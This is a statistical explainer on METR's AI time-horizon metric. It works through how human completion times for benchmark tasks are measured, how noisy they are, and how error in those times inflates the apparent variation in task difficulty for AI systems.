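# Measurement error in task lengths and real differences in task difficulty in benchmark estimates of AI capability

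## How task length is turned into a measure of AI capability

The *time horizon* of an AI system is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because an ordinary benchmark score, such as 60%, means little to anyone who does not know the tasks. Most of them work at METR, a research non-profit that has since published horizons for many leading AI systems. In METR's January 2026 figures, the 50% horizon ranged from about 3.5 minutes for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

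Suppose two tasks in a benchmark each have a recorded human time of one hour, but most AI systems complete the first and almost none complete the second. The second task's recorded time may be too short. Perhaps the one person timed on it knew a trick, and a typical engineer would need four hours. The failures would then be unsurprising, because the task is longer than its label. Or both times may be right, and the second task requires something that AI systems do badly at any length. Kwa and colleagues describe two tasks that seem to fit this second explanation. Both are among the hardest for AI systems in their time ranges, and both require the solver to work out a hidden function while testing it as little as possible.

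METR's results contain many such contrasts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR web page of current estimates, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model succeeded at every attempt on about a third of them, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR estimates GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes in that example, so a prediction from length alone would give it close to even odds of success on all of these tasks.

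### The task suite and the horizon formula

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. For example, making a 3-by-3 crossword and making a 5-by-5 one belong to the same family. The original paper used 170 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 of those it kept. Alexander Barry breaks the suite down by source in a March 2026 analysis for METR.

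| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering) | 5 | 8 hours | Repair a language model whose embeddings someone has scrambled |

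METR measures how long each task takes humans by having skilled people attempt it under timed conditions. Each attempt is called a *baseline*, and METR combines the successful ones into a single time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable baseline. These tasks are instead given an *expert estimate*, which is a researcher's or expert's judgment of the task's length. A task's *recorded length*, written x below, is the natural logarithm of whichever time the benchmark assigns to it.

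Each AI system then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits one curve per system:

probability of success = logistic(β(log h − log time))

Here logistic(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The fit has two unknowns. The first, h, is the 50% horizon, because a task of length h makes the bracket zero. The second, β, is the slope, which governs how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. METR chooses the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most probable, after giving each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success probability p:

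p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a system has h = 2 hours and β = 0.8. The formula then predicts:

| Task length | β(log h − log time) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 21 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 1.11 | 75% |
| 1 hour | 0.55 | 64% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1.11 | 25% |

The 50% horizon is 2 hours and the 80% horizon is 21 minutes. A second system with the same h but a slope of 1.6 would have the same 50% horizon and an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. The 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the slope, and METR does not estimate that horizon separately. In a note for METR on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa (2026) points out that a system that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, and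 a flatter curve can cross the 80% line at a shorter length. In the original paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and METR uses skilled people with little prior knowledge of the particular project. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works unattended for two hours, because AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The task suite contains nothing longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

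### Item response theory

Educational testing has a much older version of the same problem. An exam board that wants to compare pupils who sat different papers needs to know how hard each question was, and much of its evidence is who got the question right. Item response theory is the family of statistical methods that estimates the ability of the people and the difficulty of the questions together. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, apply a standard form of it, the two-parameter logistic model, to AI benchmarks, with AI systems in the place of pupils and tasks in the place of questions:

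probability of success = logistic(d × (ability − θ))

Ability is a property of the AI system, while the other two quantities are properties of the task. θ is the task's *latent difficulty*, meaning how hard it is for AI systems, inferred from which systems solve it. A system whose ability equals θ has a 50% chance of solving the task. The multiplier d is the task's discrimination, which determines how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. A system with ability one unit above θ succeeds 73% of the time on a task with d = 1 and 95% of the time on a task with d = 3. In Barry's analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one HCAST task in which the solver must recover a hidden formula, while its successor Opus 4.6 passed 83% of the time. A jump of that size between successive systems suggests high discrimination, though it could also come from a skill particular to the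 newer system.

Latent difficulty has no natural unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every d. Readers therefore can't interpret a difficulty of 1.7 until someone ties the scale to something familiar, such as the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, call this general idea capability anchoring.

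Kwa and colleagues at METR define a task's difficulty as the log of the time it takes a human, and they let the slope vary by AI system, whereas item response theory lets it vary by task. The practical advantages are that one system's horizon does not depend on how other systems performed, the result is in minutes or hours, and the model has far fewer parameters to fit, since there are many more tasks than AI systems. The drawback is that two tasks with the same recorded time are assigned the same difficulty regardless of how AI systems perform on them, so the formula gives any one system the same chance of success on both.

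Kwa and colleagues write that tasks of equal length "vary widely in difficulty for models", and they use this to explain why errors in different systems' horizons are correlated. A suite that happens to include tasks that are easy for their length raises every system's horizon at once. Nguyen and Fithian found signs of this variation in the repeated attempts. If length fixed the chance of success and attempts were independent, about 60% of the pairings of a system with a task should be all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. The excess shows how much the recorded time leaves out, but it does not measure the spread in θ, because some of it may come from quirks of particular systems on particular tasks and not from difficulty that all systems share.

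The alternative is to estimate latent difficulty from the AI results and let recorded length predict it imperfectly:

θ = a + b × x + residual

The intercept a and slope b describe the average relationship, and the residual is the amount by which a particular task is harder or easier than its length suggests. METR's formula is the special case with a = 0, b = 1 and every residual zero. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits a model of this form to METR's public data, with a random component for each task because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Liu and colleagues, using the older 170-task suite, first estimated difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks, then fitted a straight line between difficulty and log human time. The line accounts for 81% of the variance, and one unit of difficulty corresponds to a 2.26-fold increase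 in human time.

Nguyen and Fithian replace the straight line with a flexible rising curve and split the residual into a part shared by a whole task family and a part specific to each task. Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. A straight line is a reasonable summary of the suite as a whole but a poor one for tasks of those lengths.

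### Log scales and the equivalent-time multiplier

All of these models use the logarithm of time because it represents equal ratios as equal distances. The step from 10 to 20 minutes is the same size as the step from 5 to 10 hours, 0.69 in natural logs. Timing errors are also roughly proportional to task length. Someone who works slowly may take twice as long, which adds ten minutes to a ten-minute task and ten hours to a ten-hour task. Taking logs turns this multiplicative error into an amount added or subtracted. METR uses the geometric mean, which averages the logs and converts back, for the same reason. Two baselines of 30 minutes and 2 hours have a geometric mean of 60 minutes and an ordinary average of 75.

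Raising e to the power of a standard deviation in natural logs converts it to a multiplying factor. Barry puts the standard deviation of a single baseline at 0.78, and e^0.78 is about 2.2, so an attempt one standard deviation slower than typical takes about 2.2 times as long. If the logs of the times are normally distributed, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. That distance is 1.28 × 0.78 = 1.00, and e^1.00 is about 2.7 (Barry rounds this to 3). Four out of five attempts at a task that typically takes an hour would then take between 22 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes. Some authors, including Nguyen and Fithian, use base-2 logs, in which one unit is a doubling. Multiplying a base-2 standard deviation by 0.69 gives the natural-log figure.

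The residual in difficulty needs one more step, because its units are those of θ and not of time. Suppose a task of recorded length x has a residual of e. A typical task that is equally hard has some other length x′, for which a + b × x′ = a + b × x + e. Solving gives x′ = x + e/b, so the typical task would have to be longer by a factor of exp(e/b). This factor is the *equivalent-time multiplier*. For the spread of a whole suite, the standard deviation of the residuals replaces e:

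equivalent-time multiplier = exp(SD/b)

With b = 1 and a residual standard deviation of 1, a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than expected for its length is as hard as a typical task of 2 hours 43 minutes. If b were 0.5, it would be as hard as a typical task of 7 hours 23 minutes, because difficulty would rise more slowly with length.

The multiplier does not depend on the arbitrary units of the difficulty scale. Doubling every difficulty doubles both the standard deviation and b, which leaves their ratio unchanged, so researchers who fit different models can compare their results. The multiplier does depend on the slope being roughly constant. In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, b is close to zero and the multiplier becomes enormous, mostly because time and difficulty are weakly related there rather than because the tasks are unusual.

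Even when R² is high, the unexplained spread in human time can be large. METR's tasks run from about a second to 30 hours, a ratio of roughly 100,000. Suppose the natural logs of the task times have a standard deviation of 3, which is plausible for such a range. An R² of 0.81 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, so the leftover standard deviation is 3 × √0.19, or about 1.3, which corresponds to a factor of 3.7 in human time.

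Every residual described so far is calculated from the recorded length, which may be wrong. The *true length* of a task is the log of the typical time that a stated population of skilled people would need, averaged over unlimited timings. *Length error* is the recorded length minus the true length. If the recorded length is too short, the task looks hard for its length, and its residual is positive even if it is no harder for AI systems than other tasks of the same true length. If the recorded length is correct, a positive residual reflects *genuine heterogeneity*, a real difference in difficulty among tasks of equal true length. An analyst who treats recorded lengths as exact gets a single figure, the *naive residual spread*, that combines length error and genuine heterogeneity.

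Moss says that he treated the human times as known because he lacked the raw data, and that this could matter a good deal. Replying to the post, Kwa named two sources of the residual, which are noisy times from too few baselines and differences in difficulty between tasks that take people the same average time. Collecting more baselines would reduce the noise but not the differences in difficulty. It remains to work out what makes up the residual, and in what proportions.

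## How human completion times are measured, and how wrong they are

The size of the error in task lengths depends on how a benchmark obtains its human times. METR uses a different procedure for each of its three task collections. The HCAST procedure matters most, because HCAST contains nearly all the tasks that take people longer than a minute.

### From recruitment to a recorded length

METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to Kwa and colleagues. METR tries to match each person to tasks in their field. Contractors work in the same computing environment as the AI systems, while software records their screen and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for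 finishing faster than the other people who attempt the task. METR pays for up to eight hours per task.

A human attempt succeeds if it reaches the task's target score, the same threshold used for AI systems. METR discards failed attempts and any that broke the rules, for example by using a forbidden AI tool, then takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. Suppose one person finishes a task in 40 minutes, another takes 90, and a third gives up after three hours. METR discards the third attempt, and the geometric mean of the other two is 60 minutes, so the recorded length is ln 60, or 4.09.

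Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of human work for the original suite. Their counts of the longer attempts don't quite agree. The main text gives 286 successes in 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, but the appendix gives 286 successes in about 460 attempts on HCAST alone. The success rate was therefore 51% or 62%, and METR discarded more than a third of the attempts in either case. About 76 HCAST tasks had measured times, so the average was between three and four successes per task, though some tasks had only one.

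When a task has no successful baseline, experts estimate its length from trial runs that did not follow the timing rules and from the measured times of similar tasks. Estimates account for 21 of the 169 task lengths (12%) in the original paper and 29% of those in the current suite.

Human times are most often estimated, rather than measured, for the longest tasks. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and only 5 of the 31 have measured human times. In the same revision, METR changed the human times of 26 existing tasks, and it also changed the definitions of half of those tasks.

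Even those five measured times may not show how long people took to finish. For the five RE-Bench tasks, METR fixed the length at eight hours in advance and asked people to score as highly as they could in that time. It then set the pass mark for AI systems at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Any human error therefore affects the pass mark, not the recorded time. The participants could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. If these are the five tasks METR counts as measured, no task of eight hours or more has a length that comes from timing people until they finished.

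SWAA tasks last only seconds, and METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. METR therefore had its own staff do the tasks in a custom web application. The clock started after the general instructions and stopped when the person responded. Three or four people attempted each task, and METR dropped any task that more than one person failed.

### The size of the random error

Repeated timings of the same task show how noisy a single timing is. In his March 2026 analysis for METR, Barry assumed that each successful time equals the task's true time multiplied by a random factor, and that the logs of these factors are normally distributed with the same spread for every task. He estimated the spread from tasks with at least two successful baselines, which gave the standard deviation of 0.78 quoted earlier. He reports that the model fits reasonably well and that the noise doesn't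 clearly grow or shrink with task length.

The 0.78 reflects both differences between people and luck on the day. These data cannot separate the two, because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once.

Averaging reduces this error. If a task has n successful baselines with independent errors, the variance of its length error is 0.78²/n. For expert estimates, Barry compared the task lengths researchers had estimated before anyone completed a baseline with the measured times, which gave a standard deviation of 1.05.

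| Source of the recorded length | Standard deviation of length error | 80% of recorded times are within this factor of the true time |
|---|---|---|
| One successful baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Two successful baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Four successful baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Expert estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

On these figures, an expert estimate is less reliable than a single successful timing, or baseline. The error variance is 1.10 for an estimate, 0.61 for one baseline and 0.15 for the mean of four. A suite in which 29% of the task lengths are estimates therefore has very uneven errors, and the largest are mostly on the long tasks. METR labels each time in its public data as a baseline or an estimate, so analysts can treat the two differently.

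Kwa's note on limitations for METR provides a rough check on the standard deviation of 0.78. He writes that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25%. If log times are normal with this standard deviation, the arithmetic mean should exceed the geometric mean by about 26% with four timings per task and 22% with three, both close to Kwa's figure.

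The figure for expert estimates is less certain. It comes from an earlier online comment, in which Barry recalled someone telling him that, for some of the tasks with both an estimate and a baseline, only 60% of the estimates fell within a factor of 3 of the average baseline. In a normal distribution, 60% of values lie within 0.84 standard deviations of the centre. A factor of 3 is ln 3, or 1.10, on the log scale, so the implied standard deviation is 1.10/0.84, or about 1.3.

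The two figures are inconsistent. A standard deviation of 1.05 would put about 70% of estimates within a factor of 3. The gap is wider when the two are compared as variances, because a standard deviation of 1.05 is a variance of 1.1, while the other figure gives 1.7.

Noise in the baselines might explain the difference, because the gap between an estimate and a baseline contains the errors of both. If 1.05 describes only the estimate's error, and each task in the comparison had a single baseline, the gap would have a standard deviation of √(1.05² + 0.78²) = 1.31, which is almost exactly the 1.3 derived from the remark. With three baselines per task, it would be only 1.14. Barry also says that he used the baselines as a source of truth, which suggests that his 1.05 may already include their noise. If it does, baseline noise doesn't explain the difference, and the estimates are somewhat more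 accurate than 1.05 implies. The conversion from 60% to 1.3 also assumes normally distributed errors, and the result would change if large errors were more common than that.

The better central figure is 1.05, because it is a fitted value and 1.3 is a second-hand recollection. It is still sensible to try 1.3 to test how much a conclusion depends on the choice. Both numbers come from tasks that somebody eventually completed under timed conditions. Tasks with only an estimated completion time include those that everyone failed, and researchers may judge their lengths less accurately.

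### Errors that more timings would not remove

The formula 0.78²/n covers only random error. If the people who complete a task are systematically faster than the population of interest, timing a hundred of them gives a precise estimate that is still too low.

METR's decision to count only successes is a likely source of such bias. A task might typically take METR's contractors eight hours, with log times normally distributed around that value and a standard deviation of 0.78. If everyone stops at eight hours, only the faster half succeed. The geometric mean of their times is about 4 hours 20 minutes, and recruiting more people would not correct it. The standard deviation of their log times is only 0.47, so Barry's method, applied to tasks like this one, would understate how much people differ. His 0.78 may therefore be too low for long tasks, although he found no clear trend with length.

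Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse, because a contractor could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving to an easier task. When METR applied its horizon formula to the contractors themselves, their 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours. METR had expected about eight hours, because it was paying people for up to that long, and it blames the incentives for much of the shortfall.

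A failed attempt still gives a minimum time, because someone who works on a task for six hours without solving it needs more than six hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has reached the outcome, can include such incomplete times. Kwa writes that this approach would increase METR's estimates of task length. The size of the increase depends on how many people were really trying when they stopped, since an attempt that someone abandoned out of boredom after 20 minutes gives little information about the task. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias from leaving out failures to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. They also expect it on tasks that involve guessing, because the data include the quick times from lucky guesses but leave out the unlucky attempts.

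Short tasks have a bias in the opposite direction. METR's staff watched 50 recordings of people working and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead can double the length of a ten-minute task but adds almost nothing to a five-hour one.

METR's staff disagree about which way the longest recorded lengths are wrong. Kwa and colleagues think they may be too short, because of the missing failures. Barry thinks most of them are too long, because the highest values in any noisy set tend to be those with large upward errors. Barry's argument applies more widely in the current suite, because researchers estimated the lengths of 26 of the 31 longest tasks, and the missing failures affect those estimates only indirectly, through the similar tasks used for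 comparison. But nobody has measured either effect on these tasks. Kwa also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that a consistent error in the long estimates could distort METR's view of how fast progress accelerated in 2025.

Tasks in the same family can also share errors, because researchers base some estimates on measured times for similar tasks. One unrepresentative baseline can therefore affect several recorded lengths. Suppose a family has 20 tasks, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.05. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the error in the family's average length has a standard deviation of 1.05/√20, or 0.23. If all 20 estimates share one mistake, the standard deviation stays at 1.05. Barry's noise model treats the errors as independent, as does the original paper's test that multiplied every task length by a random factor.

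Biases in recorded times make some tasks look unusually hard or easy, and so widen the naive residual spread, when they affect some tasks more than others, as missing failures and reading time do. If every recorded time were instead half of what it should be, every log length would be too low by 0.69, and the differences between tasks would not change.

### Whose time counts

A task's true length is defined only for a stated group of people, and the choice of group can matter a lot. Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories took to fix several issues, then gave the same issues to outside contractors. Fixing a plotting script that broke because of a missing folder took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Adding simple comments to ten Python files took a maintainer under 5 minutes and a contractor 93.

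Across the four issues with both times, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the repository. On the log scale, the times differ by 1.6 to 2.9, or roughly two to four times the standard deviation of a single baseline. The contractors did not know the code, and sometimes did not know the tools it used. Both groups' times are valid, since five minutes is a fair length for people who know the repository and 81 minutes is fair for skilled people who don't.

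METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code, like the contractors. Kwa and colleagues ran three AI systems on the same issues and found that the results roughly matched the contractors' times, while the maintainers' times predicted them poorly. For example, none of the AI systems completed the commenting task in about 30 attempts, although a person who knew the code needed less than five minutes. This supports METR's decision to use people new to the code, but the evidence comes from very few tasks.

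Skill also affects the times, though METR has no comparable measurement of how much. Its contractors are probably faster than the average software engineer and slower than engineers at leading AI companies. A benchmark can use any of these groups as its standard, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, is a case where an analyst changes the population partway. Its annotators sorted each issue into one of four time ranges, based on how long it would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues needed a single time for each issue to compute horizons, so they took the geometric mean of the ends of its range, which gave 3.9 minutes for issues marked as under 15 minutes.

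Contractors then took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of those supposedly quick issues. The geometric mean was 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the assigned length. On two issues in the range of one to four hours, contractors averaged 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120. Newcomers seem to need a similar amount of time to learn the code whether the fix is large or small, so learning accounts for most of the time spent on small fixes. Seven timings on six issues are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but the difference between short and long issues is clear enough to rule out multiplying every SWE-bench time by one constant.

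### Human times in other benchmarks

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks in which an AI system operates a desktop computer, for example to file an expenses claim using several websites and documents. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active operation, and the benchmark's developers estimate that 69.6% take longer than an hour. Two annotators independently complete every task as part of quality control. If the developers timed both annotators, the difference between their times would give a noise estimate like Barry's, covering every task.

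These hours are not directly comparable with METR's. Active operation covers only time spent using the computer, whereas METR's times for HCAST tasks also include reading the instructions. The annotators are also a different population. The developers trained them for the project, and they prepared for unfamiliar fields by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying out the software. Two people from the same team may also share habits that make their times agree more closely than two strangers' would.

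Security contests provide many human completion times at little cost. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text, and the organisers log when each team succeeds. Some analysts use the time of the first solve as the task's length, but that time gets shorter as more teams take part. Suppose a problem typically takes an hour and the teams' log times have a standard deviation of 0.78, as in METR's baselines. The fastest of 10 teams would typically finish in about 18 minutes, and the fastest of 100 in about 8 or 9. Two equally hard problems from contests of different sizes would therefore have different recorded lengths.

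The clock in a contest usually starts when the organisers release a problem, which pushes the recorded time up by including any time the winning team spent on other problems first. Several people may also work on a problem at once, so an hour on the clock can represent several hours of labour. These errors vary with the contest's size, schedule and rules, so problems in the same contest will tend to share them.

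A language model can estimate completion times without anyone attempting the tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other computer work. They asked a small model, gpt-5-mini, how many minutes of active work each user request would take an experienced person without AI. By its estimates, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

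The model's time estimates were tested on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that records how quickly people solve each problem. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average of the five fastest solve times and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. They were generally longer than the fastest solve times, as one would expect, since they are for an experienced person and the fastest times come from the five quickest competitors on a site full of specialists.

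A correlation of 0.65 means that a linear fit to the model's estimates accounts for about 42% of the variance in the fastest solve times. Some of the remaining variance is noise in the solve times, so the model may track difficulty better than the correlation suggests. But the correlation would still be 0.65 if every estimate were multiplied by five, so it can't show whether the estimates are too long or too short by a constant factor. It also doesn't give the standard deviation of the model's log errors, which is needed to compare these estimates with Barry's 0.78 and 1.05.

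Codeforces problems are also short, self-contained puzzles, while the requests behind the study's main finding are supposed to represent more than a day's work. The test is good evidence that the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, but it provides very little evidence about whether a request the model estimates at eight hours would take a person eight hours. Only measured times for tasks of that length could settle that question.

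## How length error enters the residual difficulty term

In a fitted difficulty model, noise in the human times flattens the line relating length to difficulty and widens the scatter of tasks around it. The equivalent-time multiplier depends on the scatter divided by the slope, so both changes raise it.

### The slope and the residual

A task's recorded length and latent difficulty can be written as

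x = t + u

θ = a + b × t + ε

Here t is the true length and u is the length error, which has variance ω². The term ε is how much harder or easier the task is than others of the same true length, and its variance, σ², is the genuine heterogeneity. The derivation assumes that u averages zero and is unrelated to t and ε. The analyst knows x and can infer θ from the AI results but does not know t, so the analyst fits a straight line to predict θ from x.

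The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. The length error adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at b × Var(t), but it raises the variance of the predictor to Var(t) + ω². The slope is therefore

fitted slope = b × Var(t) / (Var(t) + ω²) = r × b

The fraction r is the *reliability* of the recorded lengths, the share of their variance that is variance in true length. Statisticians call the flattening *attenuation*. It happens because the longest recorded lengths tend to be overestimates. Those tasks are easier than their recorded lengths suggest, which pulls the line down at the long end. The opposite happens at the short end.

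The total variance of θ is b² × Var(t) + σ². The fitted line accounts for r × b² × Var(t) of this, which leaves σ² + (1 − r) × b² × Var(t). By the definition of r, (1 − r) × Var(t) equals r × ω², so

residual variance = σ² + r × b² × ω²

Genuine heterogeneity enters the residual unchanged. Length error adds b² × r × ω², where r × ω² is the variance of true length among tasks with the same recorded length and b² converts that variance to the difficulty scale.

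Carroll and Ruppert (2002) derive the same results in a short course on measurement error. They simulate 50 data points with a true slope of 1 and a residual variance of 1/9. The true predictor and its measurement error each have a variance of 1, so the reliability is one half. In a large sample, the fitted slope would be 0.5 and the residual variance would be 1/9 + 1/2, or 0.61, more than five times its true value.

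Collecting more tasks does not fix this, because the estimated slope converges to the wrong value. *Berkson Error* (2026) simulated 1,000 datasets with a true slope of 0.8. The average estimate was 0.54, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope.

The difficulties are estimates too, since each depends on a limited number of AI attempts. Error in θ is less harmful than error in x because, as *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024) explains, independent error in the outcome adds to the residual without biasing the slope. This extra noise remains in the residual when analysts estimate difficulty first and fit the line afterwards, as Liu and colleagues did.

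### One mistimed task

Suppose a task would typically take a skilled person four hours, but its only successful baseline came from someone who finished in one hour. The task is no harder for AI systems than other four-hour tasks. Let b = 1, and let the geometric mean of the recorded lengths in the suite be one hour, so that the fitted line gives the correct difficulty at one hour.

The line predicts the difficulty of a one-hour task, so the residual is ln 4, or 1.39, even though ε is zero. The whole timing error therefore appears in the residual as unusual difficulty.

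The analyst then converts the residual into human time. If the reliability is 0.9, the fitted slope is 0.9 instead of 1, so the multiplier is exp(1.39/0.9), or 4.7. The fourfold timing error therefore makes the task look as hard as a typical task of 4 hours 40 minutes.

The same thing happens to the spread of the whole suite. Dividing the residual variance by the square of the fitted slope gives

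(naive SD / naive slope)² = σ²/(r² × b²) + ω²/r

With perfect timings, the right-hand side would be σ²/b². Suppose σ = 1, b = 1, ω = 0.78 and r = 0.8. The correct multiplier for a task one standard deviation harder than typical is e¹, or 2.7. Length error increases the residual variance, which would raise the multiplier to 3.4 even with the correct slope. It also flattens the slope, which raises the multiplier further, to 4.6.

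### A benchmark with no genuine heterogeneity

A small artificial benchmark shows how large this effect can be. It has ten tasks, two at each of five true lengths. Difficulty depends only on true length, with b = 1 and σ = 0. In each pair, one task's recorded length is half its true length and the other's is double. These fixed errors make the arithmetic exact, and a large simulation with random errors of the same variance would converge to the same slope and spread.

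| True length | Multiplier when the recorded length is half | Multiplier when the recorded length is double |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.0 (recorded as 7.5 minutes) | 0.25 (recorded as 30 minutes) |
| 30 minutes | 1.4 (recorded as 15 minutes) | 0.35 (recorded as 1 hour) |
| 1 hour | 2.0 (recorded as 30 minutes) | 0.50 (recorded as 2 hours) |
| 2 hours | 2.8 (recorded as 1 hour) | 0.71 (recorded as 4 hours) |
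| 4 hours | 4.0 (recorded as 2 hours) | 1.0 (recorded as 8 hours) |

The variance of the true lengths is twice the variance of the errors, so r and the fitted slope are both 2/3. The residual standard deviation is 0.57, so the multiplier for the suite is exp(0.57/0.67), or 2.3. Tasks of equal length are equally difficult here, but an analyst who trusted the recorded lengths would conclude that their difficulty varies by a factor of 2.3.

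The AI results would seem to support that conclusion. Two of the tasks have a recorded length of one hour, but one actually takes 30 minutes and the other two hours. A system with a true 50% horizon of one hour and a logistic slope of 1 would succeed on 67% of attempts at the shorter task and 33% at the longer one. Adding more attempts or more AI systems would only make this difference clearer.

The difficulty model in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses a single spread parameter for all departures from the fitted line, including those caused by noisy human times, so it can't separate length error from real differences in difficulty.

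### Why the range of task lengths matters

Reliability depends on both the size of the errors and how much the tasks differ in true length. The same error matters much less when tasks range from one second to twenty hours than when every task takes about an hour. The table assumes true lengths evenly spread on the log scale and no genuine heterogeneity. It uses Barry's error figures of 0.78 for one baseline and 1.05 for an expert estimate.

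| Range of true lengths | Reliability, one baseline | Multiplier, one baseline | Reliability, expert estimate | Multiplier, expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 20 hours | 0.94 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 30 minutes to 8 hours | 0.51 | 3.0 | 0.37 | 5.7 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.21 | 5.5 | 0.13 | 19 |

When true lengths span only a factor of four and each task has one baseline, 79% of the variance in recorded length is error. The residual standard deviation is smaller in this narrow suite than in the widest one (0.36 against 0.76 when b = 1), but the slope falls much further, from 0.94 to 0.21. The multiplier depends on the ratio of the residual standard deviation to the slope, so the small slope raises it to 5.5.

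Recorded lengths can be highly reliable over the full range and still be a poor guide to the order of tasks of similar length. Most of the variance in true length comes from tasks that last seconds and tasks that last hours, and no plausible timing error would reverse their order. Within a suite like the one in the top row, recorded length would account for only about a fifth of the variation in true length among tasks with recorded lengths between 30 minutes and 2 hours.

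The bottom row describes a benchmark whose *true* lengths are all similar, so it doesn't show the effect of selecting tasks by recorded length. If an analyst takes a window of recorded lengths from the middle of a wide suite, the slope within the window stays close to the slope for the whole suite, because the true lengths of the selected tasks extend well beyond the window.

The range from 90 minutes to 3 hours, where GPT-5 had mixed results, is one such window. If each of those tasks had a single baseline, about 80% of their true lengths would fall between 45 minutes and 6 hours. Differences in true length could therefore explain some of the contrast between the tasks GPT-5 always solved and those it never solved.

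### Classical and Berkson error

The derivation assumes *classical* error, in which measurements scatter around a fixed true value. A faulty instrument produces this kind of error. In *Berkson* error, the true values scatter around a fixed assigned value. Epidemiologists introduce it, according to *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, when they assign everyone in a group the same approximate exposure, usually the group's average.

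For task lengths, Berkson error means that t = x + e, where e has variance ω² and is unrelated to x. Substituting this into the difficulty equation gives θ = a + b × x + (b × e + ε). The coefficient on x is still b, so the error does not flatten the slope, but it adds the full variance of b × e, which is b²ω², to the residual variance.

| | Classical error | Berkson error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope | r × b | b |
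| Residual variance | σ² + r × b² × ω² | σ² + b² × ω² |
| (Naive SD / naive slope)² | σ²/(r² × b²) + ω²/r | σ²/b² + ω² |

For the same error variance, Berkson error adds more to the residual than classical error does, but less to the multiplier. With no genuine heterogeneity and an error standard deviation of 1.05, the multiplier under Berkson error is 2.9 however narrow the range of task lengths. Under classical error, it reached 19 in the suite with the narrowest range.

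The error in baselines is close to classical, because people's times scatter around a task's typical time. Averaging several baselines doesn't change the kind of error.

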